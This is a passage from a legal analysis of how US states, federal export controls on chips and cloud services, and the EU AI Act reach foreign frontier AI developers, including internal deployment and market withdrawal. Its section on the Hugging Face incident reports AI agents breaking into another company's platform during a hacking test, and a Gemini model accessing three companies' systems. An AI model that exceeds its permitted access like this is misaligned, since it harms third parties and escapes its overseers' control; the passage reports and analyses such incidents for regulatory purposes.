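The company could still argue under *Pike* that the three states' laws together burden interstate commerce too heavily. Commentators disagree about the laws' combined effect. Levi and colleagues see an emerging "patchwork", but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national framework. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the lawyer Danny Tobey calls California's and New York's laws "bicoastal pillars" of a possible federal standard.

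The duties fit the second description better. California allows 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, so a developer that reports to all three within 72 hours meets every deadline. All three accept a framework published on the company's own website, and their content requirements largely match. The audit adds cost but doesn't conflict with the other two laws. This compatibility also answers, for now, the question in *Healy* of what would happen if many states did the same. But New York's regulator can add reporting requirements by regulation, and a fourth state could require something that another forbids.

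The coalition letter in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* made a broader complaint about the 2025 bill, arguing that compliance checklists before deployment could leave consumers less safe by taking up developers' time. That objection was stronger before the amendment dropped the bill's ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

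A judge would weigh the burden on the company against the law's benefit to New York. RAISE addresses catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York has an obvious interest in avoiding those. The company's strongest argument is that RAISE adds little, because California already makes it publish nearly the same documents, which New Yorkers can read online. But RAISE also gives New York its own incident reports and the power to punish false ones, and the state doesn't have to rely on another state's Attorney General to act. A judge would probably find the burden modest and uphold the law.

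Because the company is foreign, it can also argue that the state law would stop the federal government from speaking "with one voice" in foreign trade. The Supreme Court considered this question in *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), which concerned a tax on Japanese shipping containers. A president who opposes state AI laws could support the company's argument. But in *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994), the Court upheld another California tax and gave little weight to executive statements that lacked the force of law. Both cases were about taxes, so it is uncertain how much they would matter in a dispute over safety rules.

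The Constitution therefore gives a state its own reason to require a local link. A legislature that ties its law to sales in the state can rely on *Ross* instead of depending on judges to read a link into the law. That reason would apply even if every frontier developer were American, because the usual plaintiff in these cases is a company from another state.

### The federal government against the states

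On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the bill, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. He directed the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge such laws in court, on grounds including interstate commerce. The order made a lawsuit more likely but did not suspend any state's law, because only Congress, or an agency using powers Congress gave it, can override a valid state statute.

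The federal government made its first prominent move in court in April 2026, when the Justice Department joined a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The Department relied on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, so its intervention did not test how far a state can regulate AI training outside its borders.

xAI had also sued California in December 2025, in *xAI v. Bonta*. That suit attacks the state's separate law on disclosing training data. The company objects mainly that the law takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak. In March 2026 the court refused to block the law while the case continued. Since the law already has an express link with Californian users, the case bears little on reach, but a ruling for xAI on compelled speech could threaten the published frameworks and transparency reports in all three frontier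 laws.

No court appears to have ruled on a Commerce Clause challenge to SB 53, RAISE or the Illinois Act, and Congress does not appear to have passed a statute that overrides them. When Illinois acted in July 2026, Crowell & Moring wrote that national rules were emerging from state capitals rather than Washington.

All three laws provide for possible future federal rules. California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's regulator may each designate a federal standard for incident reporting, and a developer that meets it satisfies that state's reporting duty. Illinois's bill goes further and lets a developer satisfy the whole Act by following a designated federal standard, provided that the standard requires equivalent incident reports and independent audits.

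## US federal training rules and the control of compute

Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required developers to tell the federal government about very large training runs, whether or not they planned to release the model. President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. A duty that applies to training can bind a foreign developer only if something connects the developer to the United States. Federal agencies looked for that connection in the chips and cloud services used for training.

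### The reporting duty

Section 4.2(a) directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from two groups. Companies that were developing a powerful "dual-use foundation model", or showed an intent to, had to report their current and planned training, how they protected it, who held the model's weights, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

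Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the model duty applied above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre and connected by network links faster than 100 gigabits a second, and if it had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second. The Singapore company's model exceeds 10^26 operations, and its cluster could just reach 10^20 operations a second, as with SB 1047.

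The duty applied to companies that *intended* to develop such a model, so the AI Act's question of whether a developer can owe duties before its first release did not arise.

The order did not limit the duty to American companies, but its legal basis probably did. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center describes as a Cold War-era law that gives the president powers to ensure the nation's defence. American courts would be reluctant to apply such a law to a Singaporean company in the Emirates. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls, proposed quarterly reports from "covered U.S. persons", defined as American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under American law, and anyone located in the United States. Under that definition, OpenAI would have had to report a training run in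 the Emirates, but the Singaporean company would not. BIS had not finalised the proposal when Trump revoked the order.

### Why compute might extend a state's reach

Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute is a promising point of control because large clusters are detectable, suppliers can keep a buyer from using chips, officials can count chips and operations, and very few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Data and algorithms are much harder to control because people can copy them easily and without anyone noticing.

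The concentrated supply chain is the most important of these for reach over foreign developers. A government with power over one stage of the chain can set terms for buyers everywhere, including those it could not otherwise regulate. But only a few governments have that power, and it lasts only while buyers lack another source. More efficient training methods also weaken it over time, because they let developers build equally capable models with fewer chips.

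### Reports from cloud companies

Section 4.2(c) of the order dealt with foreign developers through their suppliers. Its legal basis was separate from that of the main reporting duty. In a message to Congress, printed as *House Document 118-75*, Biden relied on a national emergency over malicious cyber activity.

Commerce proposed the rule on 29 January 2024. It would have required American companies that rent out computing power to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any that trained a large model with potential uses in malicious cyber activity. The order set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations on a cluster of the size described above. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the proposal left the final technical parameters to the Secretary of Commerce, and its definition could have covered every sufficiently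 large model.

Suppose the Singapore company rents American computing power through a reseller in Kuala Lumpur. The American provider would have had to stop the reseller from offering the service unless the reseller reported training runs of this kind. The reseller would have sent its reports to the provider, which would have passed them to Commerce. The reports would have had to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the run.

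Beyond its information requirements, the proposal would also have allowed the Secretary to prohibit or set conditions on customers from certain foreign jurisdictions, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). Heim and colleagues (2024) make a general case for this approach in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposing that cloud companies keep records, verify what customers do and sometimes enforce the rules.

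The approach is legally convenient because the United States can affect the Singapore company by giving an order to its American supplier, without claiming any power over the company itself. SB 1047's duties on cluster operators would have worked in much the same way.

However, the proposal did not on its face apply to non-American cloud companies, as Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI* points out. If the Singapore company rented from an Emirati firm that ran its own chips and resold no American service, nobody would have had to report. Commerce had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked the order.

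### How American law follows a chip

Export controls can also affect the Emirati firm, because they apply to the chips themselves. American export law covers goods leaving the United States and, under the foreign direct product rule, many foreign-made goods that have never been there.

Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes a batch of AI chips and ships them straight to a data centre in the Emirates. The rule for advanced chips works in four steps:

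1. The chip must be on a control list, which includes the processors used in large AI data centres.
2. The chip must derive from American technology. It may be the "direct product" of listed American software or technology, or it may come from a plant that is itself such a product, or that has a major component that is one.
3. The supplier must know that the chip is going to a covered destination. Since January 2025 this has meant any location in the world, so the condition no longer excludes anything.
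4. If all three conditions are met, the chip is subject to American export rules. Whether a shipment needs a licence then depends on the destination, the buyer and the use.

The second step gives the rule most of its power. A chip designed entirely outside the United States can come under American law because of a single major machine in the factory that made it. The rule also applies after the first sale, so the Emirati buyer may need American permission to transfer the chips to another country or firm.

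An export rule on chips applies because of the equipment's origin, even if the developer is foreign and trains its model abroad. But the rule regulates people who ship or transfer chips, and does not by itself require a developer to assess a model's risks or report a training run. To impose such a duty, the government has to make it a condition of receiving the chips.

### The AI Diffusion rule

BIS came closest to doing this in the last week of the Biden administration, with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule. The rule required a licence to export advanced chips worldwide, with conditional exceptions. BIS wanted AI to spread to trusted users while keeping advanced models from people who might use them for weapons, cyberattacks or mass surveillance.

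The conditions depended heavily on where a company had its headquarters. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* lists eighteen favoured places besides the United States, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan but not Singapore or the Emirates. Companies could apply for approval to build data centres abroad, subject to what King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* describes as stringent security standards and quotas. Under one quota, described in Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025), an approved company could put no more than 7 percent of its computing power in any one country outside the favoured group.

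Small buyers had an easier route, because the rule let an importer receive chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of up to 26.9 million a year without a licence. A chip's TPP is its maximum speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Each of the Singapore company's chips performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 16,000, so the limit allowed about 1,700 of them a year. At that rate the company would need almost sixty years to assemble its cluster.

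In the rule's most ambitious part, BIS (2025) extended the foreign direct product rule to the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. It treated a data centre full of controlled chips as a kind of factory and the weights as its product. If the Singapore company had trained its model on such chips in the Emirates, it would have needed an American licence to send the weights home, and BIS would have started from a presumption of refusal. The company could have avoided this requirement by publishing the weights.

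Here, control over chips extended to a model that a foreign company had trained abroad. But the licence requirement applied to moving the weights, so a company that left them in the Emirates and sold access over the internet would not have been exporting them.

Developers never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Its main duties were due to begin on 15 May 2025, but BIS announced two days earlier that it would rescind the rule, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports. BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule in the meantime. It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, removing the control on model weights but keeping the worldwide scope of the chip rule.

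### The Singapore company's four options

The Singapore company could train the same model by renting chips from an American cloud company in Texas, renting them in an American-owned data centre in the Emirates, installing its own American chips there under a licence, or using Chinese chips.

| Training run | Cloud proposal of 2024, if finalised | AI Diffusion rule, if enforced | Export rules in late 2026 |
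|---|---|---|---|
| **American cloud in Texas** | Provider reports the company and the run | Licence needed to take the weights home | No chip export, so no licence for an ordinary rental |
| **American-owned data centre in the Emirates** | American provider reports, possibly through a local reseller | Operator needs approval for the chips, and the weights are controlled | Chips need a licence unless every party is pre-approved |
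| **Company's own American chips in the Emirates** | No report | Chips need a licence, and the weights are controlled | Chips need a licence unless every party is pre-approved |
| **Chinese chips in the Emirates** | No report | Weights controlled only if the chips come under American rules | Using some Huawei chips risks a penalty |

The American government is in by far the strongest position when the training takes place in Texas. The cloud company knows who is paying, how many chips are working together and for how long. It may not be able to see what the customer is training, but a job that occupies 100,000 chips for 87 days is unlikely to be anything other than frontier training. The company can also cut the customer off. Yet as of late 2026, the federal government appears to have had no general rule that used this position. A 2026 order on frontier models relies on voluntary oversight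 and does not require licenses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

In an American-owned data centre abroad, the operator has the same information and may be able to stop the run from Seattle. Corporate structure matters because an American corporation with an Emirati branch is still a US person, whereas a subsidiary incorporated in the Emirates is a separate company. The cloud proposal would have covered such a subsidiary most clearly if it resold its parent's service. The Emirates can also regulate the data centre, and might forbid the operator from giving customer records to a foreign government.

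If the company owns its chips, the US has the most leverage before delivery. BIS could in principle refuse a licence unless the company promised to secure the weights and report every run above 10^26 operations. Once the chips are installed, the company can break that promise and the chips will keep working. BIS could then deny it further chips, which would be a serious threat to a developer that needs a new generation of hardware every year or two, but would do little to one that already had enough for the run it cared about.

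The fourth option leaves no supplier who answers to the US government. The United States still claims some legal authority, because BIS believes that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips were probably developed or made in breach of American export rules. BIS warned in May 2025 that using them risks a further violation, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*, and the prohibition also applies to non-Americans. But to punish the Singapore company, the government would need some other leverage over it, such as its American customers, bank accounts or suppliers. The United States would not have this legal claim over a Chinese chip made without any American technology.

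Compute controls lose their reach in stages. The US government first loses the ability to stop a training run, then the ability to learn about it from a supplier, and finally its legal argument about the chips.

### Chip controls and remote access in late 2026

The second and third options became harder for many companies on 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The rule rescinded AI Diffusion and introduced new limits on chips and on renting them.

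It responded to a gap in the earlier controls. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they seemed free to rent time on them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there served customers in China.

BIS now requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that will provide a large amount of computing power to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. The threshold is 12 million TPP, in one data centre or across several linked ones. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. At the speed of the Singapore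 company's chips, 750 chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so any realistic frontier run would need far more computing power than the threshold.

A data centre may also need a licence for chips it already has. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS considers authorisation necessary if an operator starts using installed chips to serve such customers above the threshold. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that select products in an online shop, are exempt.

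This control depends on both the chip's origin and the customer's nationality. The Singapore company can still rent American chips abroad without a licence, even though it is foreign and trains frontier models. If a Beijing company bought it, the same rental would need a licence, even if its model, staff and building stayed the same.

The other new limits restrict the Singapore company more. Advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence, although BIS exempts American-headquartered companies that meet reporting conditions. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that chips going to the Emirates also need one, except in transactions among certain pre-approved entities. The company therefore needs American permission to install a cluster in its home country or in the place where it trains.

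BIS's authority over compute rentals is open to challenge. It previously advised that "providing computational capacity would not be subject to" its export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this advice and notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. BIS now maintains that its rules have prohibited many of these arrangements since October 2023, when it restricted chips destined "for an entity" headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of the agency's claims about past arrangements contestable.

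BIS's best defence is that it regulates what happens to a controlled chip rather than computing services. This argument is convincing for a new shipment to a data centre with known Chinese customers, but much less so when an operator signs a new customer without moving its chips, since it is hard to see what the operator has exported or transferred.

Even with clear authority, BIS depends on others to find out who is using the chips. It expects exporters to keep records of data centres' checks on their customers, and to treat a refusal to provide information as a warning sign. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reports that advanced Nvidia chips had recently turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom, which suggests that earlier checks missed a lot.

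Location verification would help detect chip smuggling. A server at a known place sends a coded challenge to a chip and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed to require some form of location check in exported chips. But a company in Shenzhen may be renting a chip that is still in Johor, so location checks cannot replace checks on customers.

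It is hard to establish how much frontier training already happens outside American-controlled supply, because developers often do not disclose which chips they used. Chinese companies' efforts to rent American chips suggest that domestic ones were not yet a full substitute in the mid-2020s, though that may change quickly. A developer can also compensate for slower chips by using more of them or training for longer. On 100,000 chips half as fast as those in the example, the Singapore company's run would take 174 days instead of 87, which is costly but quite possible.

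### Can a training duty reach abroad without compute?

A state can impose duties on foreign developers at the training stage through its control of compute, as the American rules suggest, or through at least three other links to the developer.

Corporate nationality is the simplest basis for regulating training abroad. The United States could require every American company to report large training runs wherever they take place, as the BIS proposal of September 2024 would have done. If most frontier developers are American or Chinese, those two countries could cover most frontier training this way without controlling chips. However, a nationality rule doesn't help a country regulate foreign companies.

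A country can reach some foreign companies through their staff and assets in its territory. If the Singapore company's engineers run the Emirati cluster from an office in San Francisco, American authorities can question the staff and seize the company's property there. The United States might reasonably require that office to report the run. But this link is fragile, because the company could move a few dozen engineers much more easily than it could replace 100,000 chips.

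The third possibility is to impose training duties on developers that place their models on the market, as the AI Act does. This works even if the chips are Chinese and the data centre is in the Emirates, so the EU does not need to control compute to regulate a developer that wants European customers.

Compute still has two advantages over nationality and sales as a basis for regulation. A cloud provider can report a training run even if the developer does not, whereas a regulator that relies on the other two mostly has to trust the developer's own account. The provider can also stop the run, while a regulator in Brussels can only threaten later consequences. A legislature could combine the approaches, for example by requiring developers that sell in its market to submit records from their compute supplier.

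The claim therefore holds only in a narrower form. If a developer has no corporate tie, staff, assets or customers in a state, controlling compute is the only practical way for that state to impose a duty on the developer's training. The model's harmful effects might justify such a duty in law, but they would not help the state find out that the training run was happening.

Few states have this control over compute. The United States has it through chip technology and its cloud companies. Countries that host data centres also have some. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and electricity use, which could help it learn about a Singaporean developer's training run in Johor, but not one in the Emirates.

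## Models kept off the market or used only by their developer

A developer can lawfully avoid the AI Act's duties on models by keeping a model out of the EU, though it loses the revenue the model would have earned there. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies when a developer uses a model only in its own work and doesn't sell it.

### When leaving pays

The Brussels effect works only if companies want to stay in the European market. Anu Bradford, the law professor who coined the term, gives five conditions for it. The EU must have a large market, the capacity to regulate and strict rules. Those rules must target something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital. Companies must also find it impractical to make a separate version for Europe.

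*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* applied similar conditions to the draft AI Act in 2022, before the draft had a chapter on general-purpose models. It predicted that the size of the European market would encourage firms to comply rather than leave, but that only some products would follow EU rules worldwide. Medical devices were likely to do so, and credit scoring was less likely because its markets are more regional. A separate European version costs most when a company has to change a basic feature early in development and then maintain two sets of technology.

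The Singapore company's choice depends on simple arithmetic. Suppose it can earn $120 million a year in the EU before compliance costs, and complying there costs $30 million. If it sells the compliant version everywhere, slower launches and weaker features cost it $20 million a year in other markets. It could instead pay to maintain a separate version for the EU. All the figures in the table are invented.

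| $ million a year | Separate version is expensive | Separate version is cheap | New model adds little in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from the EU before compliance | 120 | 120 | 40 |
| Cost of complying in the EU | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Cost of a separate version | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Profit lost elsewhere by complying everywhere | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **Result of complying everywhere** | 70 | 70 | −10 |
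| **Result of complying only in the EU** | 40 | 80 | −40 |
| **Result of staying out** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Best choice** | Comply everywhere | Comply only in the EU | Stay out |

A company can comply either by offering one compliant model everywhere, which would lose it some profit outside Europe, or by making a separate version for Europe. It stays out of Europe if its profit there would be less than the cost of compliance plus the cheaper of these two options. Otherwise, it complies everywhere if a separate version would cost more than the profit it would lose outside Europe.

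The last column shows why a developer might withhold a model even though Europe is a rich market. The AI Act applies to each model separately, so the company can keep selling an older model there. If the older model would still earn $80 million of the $120 million, the company compares the cost of compliance with only the $40 million that the new model adds.

The cost of a separate version depends on what the law requires. A company can cheaply label AI-generated images for European accounts only. But a rule about training data affects the weights that serve every customer. For a separate version, the Singapore company would have to repeat its run of 209 million chip-hours, which would cost about $418 million at $2 per chip-hour. It would do better to follow the rule for the whole run or keep the model out of Europe.

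Fines make staying out of the market more attractive. The maximum fine for breaching the Act's duties on models is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). For a company with $2 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $60 million. A one-in-six chance each year of paying that would add $10 million a year to the expected cost of entering.

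A developer's threat to leave Europe altogether is less credible than a threat to withhold one model. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, threatened to pull the company out of the EU over the planned AI Act. European lawmakers accused him of blackmail, and the next day he said the company had no plans to leave, according to Fortune's *OpenAI realizes that engaging with Europe, rather than threatening it* (2023).

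### Meta's multimodal models

In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its forthcoming multimodal Llama models in the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. The immediate dispute was about data protection. A month earlier, Ireland's regulator had asked Meta to pause its plans to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts.

The AI Act was probably a smaller factor. Its duties on models would not apply for another year, and that July Meta released the text-only Llama 3.1 405B without excluding Europe. Meta had trained that model with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the Act's threshold for systemic risk.

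Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024 under a licence whose use policy withheld the right to use the multimodal models from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. The policy did not stop people in the EU from using products that other companies had built on those models.

Those terms would probably not satisfy the European Commission's exclusion rule, which requires a developer to clearly rule out the model's distribution and use on the Union market, including as part of other products. Suppose an American firm builds a photo-captioning app on Llama 3.2 and sells it in Portugal. Meta's licence excludes developers based in the EU, but this firm is based outside it, so its licence is valid, and Meta's policy allows its Portuguese customers to use the app. Under the Commission's approach, the model reaches the Union market when the app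 does, and Meta is the model's provider.

To benefit from the exclusion rule, Meta would have to forbid its licensees worldwide from supplying the model, or anything built on it, in the Union. That would give firms with international customers a good reason to choose a different model.

Meta repeated the restriction for its multimodal Llama 4 models in April 2025. In July 2026 Soares reported that Meta had not signed the EU's code of practice, unlike Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The code is voluntary, so Meta's refusal does not exempt it from the Act or show that it is keeping newer models out of Europe.

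### Why open weights are hard to withhold

A developer that sells access over the internet handles every request on machines it controls. It can check each customer's billing address and IP address, and close the accounts of people who get around the checks.

A developer that publishes weights loses control over where the model is available once someone downloads them. Someone in Toronto can lawfully download the files and post a copy on another website, where a programmer in Lyon finds it. The copy runs without contacting the developer. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit a second can transfer in less than two hours. People also compress and fine-tune published weights and release the results under new names, so the model would remain available even if the original files were removed.

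The developer can sue someone who breaks its licence, but it has to find that person first and has little commercial reason to look. A very large model is at least harder to run because it needs several expensive chips, but a European company can rent those.

Withholding a model from the EU market can protect its developer legally even if the model still reaches Europe. Under the European Commission's exclusion rule, if the developer has clearly excluded the EU market and a programmer in Lyon builds the model into a product, the developer's duties pass to the programmer.

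The Act may also be unenforceable against a developer that welcomes European users. CEPS (2026), a think tank in Brussels, points out that enforcement against open-source developers depends on European jurisdiction over them, which the Act cannot guarantee.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release publicly. According to CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a corporate network, compared with 16 for the next best model. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could fix weaknesses in their software before others found them.

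Most of these organisations were American, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase (Schaefer, 2026, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). On 11 May, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission had sought access for weeks without success, despite "four or five meetings" with Anthropic. European banks did not have the model either. OpenAI, by contrast, was sharing its own cybersecurity model with the AI Office.

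At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports that ENISA still had no effective access on 1 July, after the US government had banned exports of Claude Mythos. The New Indian Express's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the EU eventually tested Mythos, but that it took months.

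Anthropic cited the danger from attackers as its reason for this restricted release, and the US government also objected to wider access on security grounds. Avoiding the AI Act does not seem to have been the company's main reason, so weighing profits against compliance costs explains little here. A model can stay out of Europe because its developer fears misuse or because another government forbids its export.

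The Commission said publicly that it would get access "if needed" once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model only if the Act applies to that model. CMS had little doubt that Mythos was powerful enough to count as a model with systemic risk, but thought it much less clear whether the EU had any authority over it.

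Whether Anthropic supplied Mythos for use on the Union market depends on where its partners were allowed to use it. It arguably did if a partner's engineers in Dublin or Frankfurt could use the model to check their company's software, but probably did not if it limited the partners to use in the United States.

The law firm CMS suggested that Anthropic could rely on Article 2(8), which exempts research and testing before release. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but CMS thought Project Glasswing would probably not count as such testing. However, the project's partners were looking for actual weaknesses in their own software, which seems closer to using a finished model than to testing an unfinished one.

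If access for one European organisation can place a model on the market, Anthropic might have brought Mythos under the AI Act by offering to let ENISA, an EU agency, examine it. The company could argue that letting a public body evaluate a model is not a commercial activity. SB 53 avoids the problem because its definition of deployment excludes access given mainly for evaluation. The AI Act has no such wording, so a cautious developer might refuse a regulator's request for early access.

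Britain was testing Claude Mythos while European authorities had almost no view of it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher quoted in the article, noted that the UK institute had a proven record and the EU's AI Office did not. Because the model was not yet on the market, that kind of trust gave Britain more access to it than a market trigger gave the EU.

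### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. But The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that, according to Commission officials, OpenAI had informed the Commission before the incident became public, and Anthropic had done the same for similar incidents with its own models. Both accounts could be true if the Commission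 did not tell Parliament.

Whether OpenAI had to tell the Commission about the Hugging Face breach depends largely on which models took part. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that Sol was already released and available in Europe, so OpenAI had a duty to secure it and report serious incidents.

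Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues instead that the incident probably falls outside the reporting duty, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before market entry and the duty covers only models on the market. But he attributes the attack to an unreleased model, and his argument is much weaker for Sol, which OpenAI had already released. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be.

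Even for Sol, the Commission would have to show that the incident was "serious". The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious harm to property or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A break-in at a software platform does not obviously meet that definition.

Two further arguments could bring the unreleased model within the law's scope. If OpenAI made it by training Sol further, the Commission could treat both as the same model, because it counts everything a provider does after the large pre-training run as part of one model's lifecycle. If the unreleased model came from a new run, the Commission could use its intention reading and argue that OpenAI planned to release the model in Europe.

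The Commission has publicly made a broader claim. According to The New Indian Express, Regnier told AFP that the Act applies "starting from the testing phase" if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament say the rules do not cover research, testing or development.

Regnier's statement resembles the effects basis for jurisdiction in international law. The EU could probably have written a general rule based on effects, but Article 2 of the Act does not contain one.

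A better textual argument starts from the exception for real-world testing. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that Article 2(8) does not exempt tests in real-world conditions, and an agent that reaches another company's servers is acting in the real world. However, the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. OpenAI was running a laboratory test that went wrong, which fits that definition poorly.

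The AI Office has started to test these limits. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, could not independently confirm that report but quoted Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, as saying that the office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Virkkunen did not name the companies. The Commission has not announced a finding that either company broke the Act.

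OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in Europe, so they have a commercial reason to answer even if the Act does not cover the tests. A developer with no European business would have much less reason. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had also accessed three companies' systems during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*), so the Commission will probably have to settle its position soon.

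### Does the AI Act cover internal use?

Tests usually end before release, but a company may use an unreleased model in its daily work for months. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. It also cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which estimated that in early 2026 companies' best internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones.

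The best argument for applying the Act to such models has four steps:

1. Under Article 3(11), a company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its "own use in the Union".
2. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that put systems into service in the Union, even if they are based abroad.
3. A company that wants a model to do real work has to connect it to software, data and an interface, which turns it into a system.
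4. Under recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider has built it into its own system and put that system into service.

Suppose the Singapore company gives its engineers in Paris a coding assistant built on an unreleased model. On this argument, the model is on the Union market, so the company must assess the model's systemic risks and protect it against theft, even though no customer has seen it.

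The fourth step is the weak point because it rests on a recital, and Article 2(1)(a) itself does not mention putting models into service. But the recital also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, which is at least some evidence that legislators did not want developers of powerful models to avoid those duties by using the models only internally.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* also considers a broader reading of "placing on the market". The EU's deforestation regulation counts a trader's use of goods in its own business as commercial activity, and a court could do the same for models. Almost any internal use in the Union would then count as placing a model on the market. That would leave little difference between placing on the market and putting into service, which the legislators evidently meant to distinguish.

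Opponents of coverage can rely on three exclusions. Article 2(8) helps them least here, because it covers research *on* a model before deployment, and a company whose engineers use the model for everyday work has already deployed it.

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service only for scientific research. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* interprets this narrowly, partly by comparison with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which distinguishes small experiments under controlled conditions from research aimed at products. Under this reading, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to study how deception arises, but not a model that improves the training of next year's commercial model.

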